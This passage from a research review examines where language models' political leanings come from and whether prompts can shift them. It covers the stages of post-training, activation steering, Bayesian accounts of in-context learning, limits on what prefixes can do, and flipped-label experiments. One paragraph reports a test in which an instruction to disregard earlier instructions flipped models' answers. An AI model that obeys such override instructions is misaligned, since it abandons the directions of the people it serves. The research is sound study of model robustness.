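It is also unclear whether a base model's central score reflects moderation or a weak grasp of the task. The researchers dropped a fourth base model, Mistral Nemo, which always chose whichever option came first. The other three usually gave the same answer in both orders, so they were not just picking by position. But a model that answered "Support" to every question would also pass this check, and it would score near the centre on a questionnaire with similar numbers of liberal and conservative proposals. The three base models did give a near-even mix of liberal and conservative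 answers, and they were at least as inconsistent as the median voter.

Haller and colleagues' method reduces this difficulty by giving the base and tuned versions the same task. The prompt contains 60 questions with one Swiss politician's answers, and the model has to predict how that politician answered one further question. The researchers repeat this for many politicians and average the results, which keeps any one person's views from skewing the result.

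Tuning usually changed the bias only moderately, but sometimes reversed it. One statement was that it is best for a child when one parent stays home full-time. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B overestimated agreement with it by 21 percentage points, and the tuned version underestimated it by 26.5. Tuning almost eliminated the same model's 23.5-point underestimate on the benefits of digitalisation. When Haller and colleagues sorted the errors into liberal and conservative ones, only GPT-3.5 had a consistent lean, which was liberal.

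This doesn't necessarily contradict the American result, even though both studies tested Llama 3.1 70B, because predicting a particular person's answer from 60 clues is a different task from answering with no clues. Tuned Llama predicted 84% of the politicians' answers correctly, against 55% for the base version, so it used the context well. A model can do that and still lean left when a prompt contains no clues, and Haller and colleagues warn that their low scores don't rule this out.

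### Which part of post-training matters

After supervised fine-tuning, developers usually apply preference optimization, which uses pairs of responses to make the preferred one more probable. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, studied which of these steps sets a model's political positions. They took base versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3, saved copies throughout both steps, and asked the copies 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified the free-text answers as supporting, neutral or opposing.

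Most of the leaning arose early in supervised fine-tuning. When the researchers trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, most of it within the first tenth of the training steps. When they trained the same base model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and responses, the probability of a neutral answer barely increased, while that of a supportive answer rose by 15 points. Both models reproduced the most common stance in their training examples, as about 72% of the relevant WildChat material was neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca material was supportive. The makers of both datasets had intended only to teach models to follow instructions.

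Preference optimization with two popular datasets then changed little, because the preferred and rejected responses in them differ mostly in style and length. Bhatia and colleagues also wrote pairs of responses that took opposite sides. With these pairs, direct preference optimization (DPO) strongly reinforced a stance the model already favoured, but moved the model only part of the way towards the opposite stance. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) hardly changed the model's stance, because it penalises departures from the fine-tuned model.

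These experiments compare existing datasets, which differ in many ways besides politics. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, varied the politics alone. They took 200 survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans give different answers, and built eleven training sets in which the share of Democratic answers rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. After training three base models on these sets, they calculated how often each model sided with the Democrats:

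agreement = n(D) / (n(D) + n(R)),

where n(D) and n(R) are the numbers of questions on which the model gave the Democratic and the Republican majority answer. A model that copied its training data faithfully would score 0.7 after training on a 70% Democratic set. The models generally scored further from 0.5 than the mix they had learned from, so training exaggerated the imbalance. The lean also spread, more weakly, to questions that the training sets did not cover. When the models learned to reason in writing before answering, the exaggeration mostly went away, but the models still followed the mix.

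A model can acquire a political leaning even from material with no political content. Liu and colleagues had politically tilted models answer 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary test sets, one of them consisting of school mathematics problems, and trained smaller models on those answers. In every combination they tried, a smaller model trained on a Democratic-leaning model's answers ended up closer to the Democrats than one trained on a Republican-leaning model's answers. Developers often train one model on another's output, so they could introduce a political leaning without including any political examples.

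Training history also affects how much a later prompt can change a model's answers. Liu and colleagues added an instruction to disregard earlier instructions and choose the other party's answer. It flipped 58% of the relevant answers in models that had stayed neutral through two stages of training, 14% in models that had leaned Democratic through both, and 2% in models that had leaned Republican through both. These were small models trained on paraphrases of the test questions, so the figures may not apply to commercial assistants.

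Pretraining can still influence the outcome of post-training. Many developers first train a reward model, which scores responses the way human raters would, and then train the assistant to earn high scores. The reward model starts from a pretrained model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on Llama and on Gemma favoured different values, and traces the differences to the probabilities in the underlying pretrained models. The differences remained when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and quantity of the rating data. They measured values through word choice, not party politics, but a political lean could be passed on in the same way.

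### Neutral answers and what lies beneath them

Post-training moves models to the left and also makes them more likely to decline to take a side. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) compares base and instruction-tuned versions of three models on political positions taken from politicians' social media posts. Neutral answers rose from 3.1% to 22.1% in Gemma, from 5.1% to 16.2% in Qwen and from zero to 11.4% in Llama.

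A model that answers neutrally may have lost the partisan material it learned in pretraining, or it may only have stopped using it. To find out which, researchers have examined the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B, the lists of 4,096 numbers that each of its 32 layers produces as it processes text. In *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026), researchers gave the tuned version 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, asked it to identify each author's party, and recorded these numbers. They then looked for a weighted sum of the numbers, called a direction, that separates Republican tweets from Democratic ones. At layer 18, they found one that ranks a random Republican tweet above a random Democratic tweet 94.5% of the time.

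A follow-up study compared the base and tuned versions on 84 open-ended prompts, including sentence openings such as "Abortion access in America should be" and harmless ones about cooking steak. The tuned version wrote balanced, non-partisan text throughout. The researchers then examined both versions with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an internal state down into a small number of recognisable features, in this case 64 at a time. They picked out five features linked to policy content, including one for anti-Biden rhetoric and one for progressive advocacy. These features were occasionally active in the base model, but all five stayed at zero in the tuned model on all 84 prompts.

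The tuned model's internal state still sat slightly towards the Republican end of the partisan direction, with an average score of 0.169, but this does not reflect a hidden conservative lean. About two-thirds of the score was a constant that came from training the autoencoder on congressional tweets. Most of the features' contribution came from one that responds to formal, itemised writing. Republicans used that format more in the tweets, and post-training teaches assistants to write that way.

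The researchers then tried activation steering on both versions, adding the direction for a single feature to the model's internal state while it wrote. When they turned up the anti-Biden feature, the base model continued a sentence about federal diversity programmes by calling them "a joke", while the tuned model described their purpose neutrally. When they turned up the progressive feature, the base model called the same programmes a moral imperative, and the tuned model again stayed balanced. The researchers conclude that post-training left the partisan structure in place but cut its link to the text.

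Critics of post-training often call this kind of change shallow, meaning that the model behaves differently in ordinary use but keeps internal structure that could be reactivated to produce the old behaviour. The evidence supports part of this description. The tuned model can clearly still tell the parties apart, and in an earlier experiment a push along the whole partisan direction made it reverse its stance and invent political authorities. The link to the output is therefore weaker than before, but it cannot have been cut completely. The single features that failed to move the tuned model also shifted its partisan score far less than the whole direction did, by about 1.5 points against 12 at the same setting.

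Other parts of the evidence are weaker than they look. Steering moved the partisan score by the same amount in both versions, which the researchers take as a sign that the structure is intact. But adding a fixed direction to an internal state changes that score by a fixed amount in any model, so the equal shifts don't show what post-training preserved. Post-training also changed the model's internal processing, rather than only filtering the finished text. Across the 84 prompts, the tuned model used 244 different features at layer 18 and the base model used 706, and on a typical prompt fewer than a third of the active features were the same.

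A model can know about partisanship without having a partisan preference, just as anyone who follows American politics can guess the party behind a tweet, whatever their own views. The partisan direction shows that the tuned model has kept this knowledge, which it needs to answer questions about politics, but not that a left-wing or right-wing preference underlies its neutral answers. The result also comes from one small model released in 2024.

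### Does alignment require a left-wing lean?

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that even if post-training produces the lean, developers can't remove it by changing post-training without giving up their aim of making models helpful, harmless and honest. Making a model harmless means training it to avoid hate speech, discrimination and exclusion, and these aims match the moral priorities of the left. Making it honest means training it to follow the evidence and expert consensus, and people who reject that consensus on climate change or vaccines are more common on the far right. A model that is both harmless and honest will therefore side with the left more often. Hagendorff concludes that researchers who treat the lean as a defect are in effect arguing against alignment.

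He attributes the lean to post-training, citing work by Rozado and by Faulborn and colleagues. He also cites some experimental support for the point about honesty. Fulay and colleagues found that training models to be more truthful on factual questions increased their left-leaning bias.

The best reply to Hagendorff starts from his own concession that conservatives also give moral weight to loyalty, authority and sanctity, which developers' current guidelines leave out. A developer who included these values would presumably get a model with a different lean, so the lean depends on which values developers choose and is not inevitable. Hagendorff could answer that such a model would no longer be harmless, but that would define "harmless" by liberal standards and make his conclusion true by definition.

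Hagendorff's point about honesty is sound, but it covers fewer questions than his argument needs. Evidence can settle whether vaccines work, but not how high taxes should be or when abortion should be legal, and on abortion both sides say they are preventing harm. In the approval study by Stray and colleagues, GPT-5.4's two-sided answers pleased both camps almost equally. Those answers are a practical counterexample, since explaining both sides of a dispute over values is neither harmful nor dishonest. Hagendorff's argument works best as a warning to auditors. If a questionnaire counts accepting climate science as a left-wing answer, an honest model will score as left-leaning, and nobody should want to correct that.

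### How far the findings can be reconciled

The studies of training text point to pretraining as the source of the leaning, while the comparison by Aldahoul and colleagues points to post-training, but they measure different things. A correlation measures whether a model's stances follow the same pattern as the data, not how strong they are. Suppose a base model has stances of 0.1, 0.2, −0.1 and −0.2 on four policies, and post-training turns them into 0.4, 0.8, −0.4 and −0.8. Both versions have the same correlation with the training text, but the tuned model's stances are four times as strong. Pretraining could therefore set the direction of the stances, and post-training could add most of their strength. This fits the results for OLMo 3, whose stances had the same direction at every stage and differed only in strength.

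How much of the lean exists before post-training is uncertain, because base models answer political questions poorly. Ceron and colleagues found no significant stance in two of eight policy areas for the OLMo base model and in four for Pythia. Liu and colleagues did not score their base models, and always began with supervised fine-tuning because a model needs it to learn to reply with an option number. A base model near the centre may have no lean, or it may have one that a questionnaire can't detect. In the second case, some of the 3.4 points that Qwen moved would come from learning to answer questions rather than from a change in its politics.

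The evidence is firmer on what post-training can do. The same base model became mostly neutral or mostly supportive on immigration depending on which examples it learned from, and the small models in Liu and colleagues' experiments leaned towards whichever side their training data favoured. A developer who wants to change an assistant's lean should therefore look first at the supervised fine-tuning data, which in OLMo's case contains six left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. Rebalancing the pretraining text might help too, but none of these studies trained a model from scratch on rebalanced text and then applied the usual post-training, so we don't know how much of the lean would remain.

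## How does a prompt combine with what the model already prefers?

The most developed account of how a prompt combines with a stored preference compares the process to Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The stored preference is the starting probability, each demonstration in the prompt is evidence, and the answer depends on both. On this account, a prompt may fail to shift a bias because it contains too little evidence, or evidence about something else.

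### Inferring what kind of text this is

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) starts from the fact that a document usually keeps to one pattern. A short biography, for instance, tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A model that predicts text well therefore has to work out the document's pattern from the early sentences. Xie and colleagues call this pattern a latent concept.

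In their example, the prompt contains "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gave the highest probability to "Polish". Ordinary documents rarely jump from one person to the next like this, but the biography pattern still fits the list better than other patterns do. In symbols,

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt),

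where the sum runs over all the concepts the model has learned. The last factor starts from how common the concept was in pretraining, and rises or falls with how well the concept predicts the demonstrations.

Xie and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the right concept comes to outweigh any wrong one as demonstrations are added. With n demonstrations, the weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one is multiplied by exp(n·r), where r approaches a negative number as n grows. If r is −0.7, each demonstration roughly halves this relative weight, and ten demonstrations cut it to about a thousandth of its original value.

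One condition for in-context learning is that each demonstration carries enough information about the concept to outweigh the confusion from the unnatural jumps between demonstrations, which longer demonstrations help with. Another is that the right concept was among those in pretraining. In tests on small models trained on artificial text generated from five concepts, accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations, but in-context learning failed when the demonstrations came from concepts the models had never seen. If this carries over to bias, balanced demonstrations can make even-handed answers more probable only if the model already learned to answer that way in pretraining.

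### Stored preference plus evidence

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds of one hypothesis against another after seeing the evidence equal the odds beforehand, multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is under the first hypothesis than under the second. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so independent pieces of evidence add up on the log-odds scale.

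Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, use this to predict how many demonstrations a model needs before it abandons its default behaviour for a target behaviour. Their formula is

log-odds of the target = a·m + b + γN^(1−α).

The stored preference is b, the log-odds of the target when the prompt contains no demonstrations. It is negative when the model favours its default. N is the number of demonstrations, and γ and α describe how much evidence they provide. The remaining term is the effect of activation steering, where m is the steering strength and a is the effect per unit of strength. Without steering, m is zero, and so is the term.

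In one of their tests, the model labels sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative, but the demonstrations scramble the labels, so a sentence about rising profits might be labeled "negative". The model learned in training what these words normally mean, so b is strongly negative for the scrambled labels. Each demonstration that follows the scrambled scheme is evidence for it.

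Earlier measurements suggested that later demonstrations add less evidence than earlier ones, so Bigelow and colleagues model the nth demonstration as adding A/n^α to the log-odds. With α = 0, all demonstrations count equally, and the evidence grows in proportion to their number, N. With α = 0.5, the hundredth counts a tenth as much as the first. Together, the first N demonstrations add roughly γN^(1−α), where γ = A/(1−α).

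Log-odds L correspond to a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−L)), which gives an S-shaped curve. The same amount of evidence raises the target's probability from only 0.2% to 1.8% when it moves the log-odds from −6 to −4, but from 27% to 73% when it moves them from −1 to 1. An experimenter who stops after a few demonstrations may therefore see almost no change and conclude that prompting doesn't work, even though the demonstrations have brought the model much closer to switching.

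The switch comes where the two behaviours are equally probable, which means log-odds of zero:

a·m + b + γN^(1−α) = 0

N^(1−α) = −(a·m + b)/γ

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α)).

The crossover point, N*, exists only if a·m + b is negative, since otherwise the model favours the target without any demonstrations. Because of the exponent, a strong preference takes many demonstrations to overcome. Without steering, doubling b doubles the number of demonstrations needed if α is 0, but quadruples it if α is 0.5.

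### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues ran most of their tests on five sets of yes/no questions that ask the model whether it would say a given statement. They gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 demonstrations at a range of steering strengths, averaged its answers over 100 random prompts at each setting, and fitted a, b, γ and α to the averages. Predictions for data left out of the fitting correlated with the model's behaviour at 0.98, averaged over the five sets. The predicted crossover points correlated with the actual ones at 0.97. On the scrambled financial labels, the correlation was 0.96, though the model needed many more demonstrations to adopt the new scheme than it did in the yes/no tasks.

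These figures are impressive for a formula with four adjustable numbers, but they don't show that it can predict the effect of 500 demonstrations from the effect of 20. The researchers left steering strengths, not prompt lengths, out of the fitting, so they showed only that the formula can predict the effect of a steering strength it wasn't fitted to. Many of the measurements also lie on a plateau near 100%, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve with any S-shaped curve.

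The researchers also chose the main tasks because they expected the model to switch almost completely within 128 demonstrations, so the results can't show how often prompting overrides a stored preference that easily. The formula covers only the choice between a target and everything else, and it describes average behaviour rather than the answer to any single prompt. For traits the model already favoured, such as an interest in science or music, the correlation dropped to 0.87. Most of the models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters. The one larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, fitted the formula just as well (0.98) and switched after only a few demonstrations. That is encouraging for prompting, but the evidence comes from one model released in 2024.

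A good fit also doesn't prove that Bayesian updating produces the curve. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) compared a related Bayesian formula with three other curves, using small models trained on artificial text. When fitted to all the data, the curves performed almost equally well, with a plain logistic curve slightly ahead. The Bayesian formula was better at extrapolation. When fitted to the first 5% of each learning curve and used to predict the rest, it had an average error of 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the best alternative. The results on steering don't include this kind of test, but this one used only toy models.

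Arora and colleagues' formula has separate terms for how probable a model considers each task beforehand and how well it can perform the task, so they could measure how post-training affects each. They took models that had learned five artificial sources of text equally well and trained them further on one. A small amount of this training strongly raised the prior probability of that source but had little effect on the models' knowledge of the other four. If the same is true of political material, light post-training of the kind discussed in the previous section would mostly change b, and a prompt could still elicit the answers it made less likely by giving enough evidence for them.

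### A worked example with invented numbers

Bigelow and colleagues' formula assumes that every demonstration fits the target. Someone who wants neutral answers would use balanced demonstrations, which fit both the biased and the neutral behaviour to some degree. The same reasoning still works, but each hypothesis must now assign a probability to each answer.

Suppose that a model has two hypotheses about how political questions get answered. Under the "leaning" hypothesis, 80% of answers are on the left. Under the "even" hypothesis, 50% are. Training has left prior odds of 99 to 1 in favour of "leaning". With no demonstrations, the share of left answers is

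0.99 × 80% + 0.01 × 50% = 79.7%.

Demonstrations about geography, like those in the earlier subsidy example, leave this share unchanged. They are equally likely under both hypotheses, so they multiply the odds by 1, however many the prompt contains.

Balanced political demonstrations are different. Take a pair, one answered from the left and one from the right. The "even" hypothesis gives this pair a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the "leaning" hypothesis gives it 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The pair therefore favours "even" by 0.25/0.16 = 1.5625, which is 1.25 per demonstration, since 1.25 × 1.25 = 1.5625. To cancel prior odds of 99 to 1, we need

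1.25^N = 99, so N = ln 99 / ln 1.25 = 4.595 / 0.223 ≈ 21.

After 21 demonstrations, the two hypotheses are about equally probable, but the answers are not yet neutral, because the left share is still 65%, halfway between 80% and 50%. If the evidence grows only with the square root of N, as it does when α is 0.5, reaching the same point takes about 424 demonstrations, because √N has to reach 20.6.

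| Demonstrations, if each counts fully | Demonstrations, if evidence grows with √N | Share of left answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 79.7% |
| 10 | 100 | 77.4% |
| 20 | 400 | 66.0% |
| 30 | 900 | 53.3% |
| 40 | 1,600 | 50.4% |

The first ten balanced political demonstrations in a prompt remove barely two percentage points of the bias, even in the favourable case, but the next twenty remove most of the rest.

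The initial share of left answers is also a poor predictor of how hard the bias will be to shift. With prior odds of 999 to 1 instead of 99 to 1, the model would start at 80.0% instead of 79.7%, a difference that few audits could detect. It would need 31 demonstrations instead of 21 to reach equal odds, or about 958 instead of 424 under the square-root rule.

One-sided demonstrations would work faster than balanced ones. Each answer from the right favours "even" over "leaning" by a factor of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so five of them shift the odds about as much as 21 balanced demonstrations. But they could overcorrect, because a real model probably also has a "right-leaning" hypothesis. If that hypothesis puts only 20% of answers on the left, each right-wing demonstration favours it over "even" by a factor of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. With enough of them, the model's answers would move past neutral to the right.

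Real political demonstrations also fit more than two hypotheses. A balanced set might come from someone undecided on everything, or someone firmly on the left about taxes and firmly on the right about immigration. A model that infers the second would give lopsided answers on both topics, although they could balance out overall.

### Where models depart from Bayes' rule

Coin flips are a good test of the Bayesian account because researchers can calculate the ideal answer exactly. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, asked several small open models to complete sentences such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". Every model favoured heads. When the prompt stated how often the coin landed on heads, the base models largely ignored that figure and still gave heads a probability of about 60–80%. The instruction-tuned versions did somewhat better,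 mainly when the stated figure was 0% or 100%.

Describing the coin mostly failed to correct the models' preference for "heads", a stored preference with almost no political content. Showing them a series of flips worked better. As few as three flips brought Llama 3.1 8B noticeably closer to the right probability, and more flips helped further, although even 100 did not get it all the way. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the errors come mostly from the starting bias rather than from faulty updating.

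However, the models gave more weight to recent flips. Their behavior best fit a Bayesian calculation in which each new flip reduces the weight of everything before it, including the starting bias. In Llama 3.1 8B, that weight fell by 12% per flip for the base version, a memory of about eight flips, and by 53% for the instruction-tuned version, a memory of about two. Mistral 7B's memory instead grew longer after tuning. Gupta and colleagues measured this on a coin whose bias changed halfway through, which may have led the models to discount old flips.

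A short memory helps correct a bias because the stored preference fades sooner, but it also makes the answers depend on the last few demonstrations instead of the whole set. A prompt with 20 left answers and 20 right ones could still bias the answers if the last three demonstrations agree. This fits the finding by Zhao and colleagues that the last example in a prompt can outweigh the others.

The size of the update can also be wrong. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models 100 coin flips, one per conversation turn, and compared the models' predictions with the ideal ones. The predictions usually moved in the right direction, but smaller models often moved too little and larger ones frequently overshot towards 0% or 100%. In the worked example, a model that overshoots might need fewer demonstrations than calculated, or its answers might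 swing past neutral. These models are much simpler than a current assistant, and predicting coin flips is much simpler than discussing abortion, so figures such as 21 and 424 are best read as showing how the answer depends on the assumptions.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, reject the Bayesian account. Their test relies on the idea that a model can't learn anything new from data it generated itself. If a Bayesian model generates extra data points, adds them to the prompt and predicts again, its prediction should stay the same on average. The predictions of Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 drifted in some settings, especially when the generated sequences were long. A model whose predictions drift this way can also give different predictions when the same data appear in a different order.

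This rules out the claim that those models followed Bayes' rule exactly, and nobody has shown that newer ones do. It is weaker evidence against the looser claim that matters here, that a stored preference and the evidence in a prompt both affect the model's answer and that their effects roughly add up. Gupta and colleagues make only the looser claim. They say that the models' predictions behave in a Bayesian way, not that the models carry out the calculation.

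Users also have little control over how a model weighs its prior against the evidence in a prompt. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that ordinary in-context learning fixes this balance during training and offers no direct way to adjust it, so users can add evidence but can't directly set how much weight the model gives it.

### Behaviour that a prompt cannot select

In the worked example, the "even" hypothesis started with a probability of 1%. If it had started at zero, no amount of evidence would have raised it. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to work out what a prompt can achieve in principle. An ideal Bayesian model can be prompted into any single behaviour that had a non-zero probability in pretraining. Prompting may fail to produce a substantially new behaviour, or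 a mixture of several old ones.

One experiment used small networks trained to predict flips of coins of every possible bias. A soft prompt, which consists of freely adjustable numbers in place of words, then adapted them to a coin with a bias of 0.2. Six of these adjustable inputs were enough for near-perfect predictions, and did better than the best sequence of six actual flips. A second experiment used a mixture, in which each sequence came from either a 0.2 coin or a 0.8 coin. No prompt could make the networks predict this mixture optimally, but changing their parameters could.

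A mixture is hard to maintain because evidence tends to narrow it to one possibility. This affects some kinds of "balanced" model more than others. A model that gives each side of a question half the time is like a single fair coin, which a prompt can select. A model that imitates a divided electorate, with half of the simulated voters consistently on the left and half consistently on the right, is more like a mixture, and a long prompt would tend to narrow it to one type of voter.

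Genewein and colleagues caution that it is hard to tell which behaviours are new to a frontier model, since nobody knows exactly which ones its training covered. An even-handed summary of a political dispute is surely not new to a model trained on encyclopedias. So for most political and social biases, the model can probably already produce a neutral alternative, and the practical problem is that this alternative starts with a low probability.

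### What a prompt changes inside the model

The Bayesian account describes how a model behaves, but not the computation behind that behavior. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) examine that computation and find a limit on how added text can affect attention, the step in which each token collects information from the other tokens.

Within an attention layer, the model calculates a score s(i,j) for how relevant token j is to token i, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

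A(i,j) = exp(s(i,j)) / Σ exp(s(i,r)),

where the sum runs over all tokens r. The output for token i, written t(i), is the average of what the tokens contribute, using these weights. (Real models run several such calculations side by side in each layer.)

Now we put one extra token, the prefix, in front of the text. In the first layer, the scores between the original tokens stay the same, because they depend only on those tokens. The prefix merely adds a term to the sum in the denominator. If the prefix receives a weight of P(i), the new weights for the original tokens are

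A′(i,j) = A(i,j) × (1 − P(i)).

Adding a prefix to a prompt shrinks all of a token's attention weights on the original text by the same factor within a layer. Suppose the token "she" gives weights of 0.6 to "nurse", 0.3 to "engineer" and 0.1 to the rest of the sentence. If a prefix takes half of the attention, these become 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. "Nurse" still gets twice as much attention as "engineer", and no prefix can reverse that order in this layer.

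The output changes in an equally restricted way:

t′(i) = P(i) × v + (1 − P(i)) × t(i),

where v is what the prefix contributes. The result is a blend of the old output and a fixed vector that does not depend on the text being processed. A longer prefix supplies several such vectors, but the old output still enters only in scaled-down form. Demonstrations placed before a question count as a prefix in this sense, so the limit applies to them too. It does not necessarily apply to text that comes after the question. Petrov and colleagues leave open whether putting an instruction last gives it more power.

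An experiment illustrates the limit with a tiny model, made of one layer with a single attention calculation, that had learned to sort numbers in ascending order. Retraining all its parameters taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy. Training only a prefix, with the parameters unchanged, gave 0% accuracy because the model still looked for the smallest number first.

A similar model that had learned four tasks gave a very different result. Without a prefix, it had no indication of which task to do, so it got each one right about a quarter of the time. A prefix of length one raised accuracy to at least 90% on whichever task the researchers chose. The prefix selected a skill the model already had, just as evidence selects a hypothesis in the Bayesian account.

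The restriction on attention weakens with a second layer, because that layer works on the output of the first, which now contains some of the prefix's contribution. Petrov and colleagues show that the new score between two tokens has four parts: a constant, a part that depends only on the token collecting information, a part that depends only on the token supplying it, and a scaled-down version of the original score. The part that depends on the supplying token can make "engineer" more prominent than "nurse", so the order of the attention weights can change. The prefix still can't freely change how the model matches particular pairs of tokens, which retraining can. Further processing between the layers complicates the prefix's effects, and real models have dozens of layers.

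*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes significantly altered attention patterns in full-sized language models, and that longer prefixes altered them more. Some of this change could be the uniform shrinking that Petrov and colleagues' formula allows. But the prefixes still performed badly, so the researchers doubted that fixed attention was the cause of the poor performance. Gupta and colleagues also found almost no relationship between how much attention a model gave to a set of coin flips and how accurate its estimate was, so attention weights are a poor guide to whether a prompt is working.

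Petrov and colleagues suggest that their limit explains why Kossen and colleagues found that demonstrations could not overcome what models had learned in pretraining. The Bayesian explanation is that the prompts contained too little evidence. If the architecture is the obstacle, adding demonstrations should stop helping before the model fully reverses, whereas a model held back by a strong prior should eventually switch. Llama 3.1 8B adopted the scrambled financial labels after enough demonstrations, which favours the Bayesian explanation for that task. Giving a known label to a familiar kind of sentence requires no new skill, and neither does answering "no" instead of "yes" to a question about insurance subsidies. Petrov and colleagues say that they worked mostly with toy problems, and that how far the limit applies to large models is still an open question.

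## Can examples in the prompt overturn a preference learned in training?

Researchers test this by reversing the labels of the examples in the prompt. In training, a model learns that a review such as "A delight from start to finish" is positive. The prompt labels that review "negative", gives "I walked out after an hour" the label "positive", and reverses the label of every other example too. It ends with a new review, perhaps "Funny, warm and beautifully acted", for the model to label. The model writes "positive" if it relies on its training and "negative" if it follows the examples.

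Suppose a model labels 90% of reviews correctly when the demonstrations are correctly labeled. If demonstrations with flipped labels completely overturned what it had learned in training, it would reverse all its usual answers, so 90% would match the flipped labels, and it would be as confident as before. A result near 50% is ambiguous, because the model could be guessing, or it could be following the demonstrations on some reviews and its training on others. Some researchers score answers against the true labels, so a model that follows the flipped labels has low accuracy. To make results comparable, the percentages for flipped labels below are the share of answers that match the flipped label, which is 100% minus the accuracy when there are two labels.

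### Early results, 2022 to 2024

The dispute began with models that are now obsolete. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min and colleagues randomly relabeled the demonstrations in the prompt and found that performance dropped only marginally. They concluded that demonstrations show a model the format, the possible labels and the kind of text to expect, but don't teach it which label belongs to which text. But random labels are a mild test, because with two possible labels about half of the random ones are right, so the prompt contains no consistent rule that opposes the model's training.

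Kossen and colleagues repeated the experiment and came to a different conclusion. They point out that Min and colleagues used a fixed 16 demonstrations, did not examine the models' probabilities, and tested only one model with more than 20 billion parameters. Kossen and colleagues used as many demonstrations as would fit in the prompt and recorded the probability of each label. Random labels in the demonstrations made Llama 2 70B's predictions worse on all nine tasks, and the typical probability it gave the correct label on film reviews fell by about 40%. They also asked models which of two members of the research team had written a private message, a task the models could not have learned from their training text. All but one of the models did better than chance, so models can learn a new rule from demonstrations.

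A rule that contradicts training is harder to learn. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped the labels in six two-label tasks, with 16 demonstrations per label. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 gave the reversed label 77.5% of the time, while a complete reversal would have produced 90.3%. Google's PaLM reached 69% at best, and the GPT-3 models gave the reversed label no more often than chance. The researchers concluded that only large models can override what they learned in pretraining. That conclusion is partly circular, since they counted even the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 as "small" because it behaved like the small models.

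Wei and colleagues also found that Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM that Google tuned to follow instructions, never did better than chance at following flipped labels. They took this as evidence that instruction tuning makes a model rely more on the usual meanings of words. But text-davinci-002, which OpenAI also tuned to follow instructions, followed flipped labels better than any other model they report figures for, so the effect may depend on how a developer tunes the model.

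### What accuracy hides

Kossen and colleagues ran their own flipped-label test on the LLaMA, Llama 2 and Falcon models. They measured performance at every prompt length, from no demonstrations up to a full context window, the maximum amount of text a model can read at once. The models learned the reversed labels significantly better than chance, but were less sure of them than of normal ones. The researchers measured this with entropy,

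H = −Σ p ln p,

where p is the probability of a label and the sum runs over all the labels. Entropy is zero when a model is certain. With two labels, it peaks at 0.69, when each has a probability of 50%. If a model gives the reversed label 90%, the entropy is 0.33, and if it gives it 60%, the entropy is 0.67. The model's top answer is the same in both cases, so accuracy can't tell them apart.

With flipped labels, entropy levelled off at a higher value than with normal labels and was still higher when the context window was full. For film reviews, the gap was 0.52 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 0.17 in the 70-billion-parameter one, which suggests that larger models come closer to a full reversal. For news articles, however, the gap grew from 0.75 in the smaller model to 1.00 in the larger. The articles had four topic labels, and the researchers shifted each label by one, so that "world"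 became "sports".

Kossen and colleagues also tried putting an instruction before the demonstrations, such as "negative means positive and positive means negative" or an order to ignore all prior knowledge. Some of these instructions helped when there were few demonstrations, but none helped when there were many, and performance again levelled off below what the model reaches with normal labels. They conclude that what a model learns in pretraining seems to have "a permanent effect that cannot be overcome through in-context observations".

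### Is the effect permanent?

These experiments cannot show that the preferences are permanent. The models' context windows held only a few thousand tokens, so the experiments could not test much longer prompts. None of the models had gone through training on human preferences, which is standard for today's assistants. The researchers thought a more capable model might reverse its answers perfectly when told to. Bigelow and colleagues also found that Llama 3.1 8B eventually adopted scrambled financial labels from one of the same nine collections.

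A gap in confidence also doesn't always produce a wrong answer. If a model assigns "negative" a probability of 60% and the software always picks the most probable label, the answer is "negative" every time. If the software samples according to the probabilities, as chatbots usually do, 40% of the answers go back to "positive". The gap that Kossen and colleagues found could therefore be harmless in one application and a serious problem in another.

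Normal labels are also a very demanding standard of comparison. In the log-odds account from the previous section, stored preference and evidence add up. Let R be the pull of the demonstrations and P the pull of the words' usual meaning. The log-odds of the label that the demonstrations support are then

normal labels: R + P
flipped labels: R − P.

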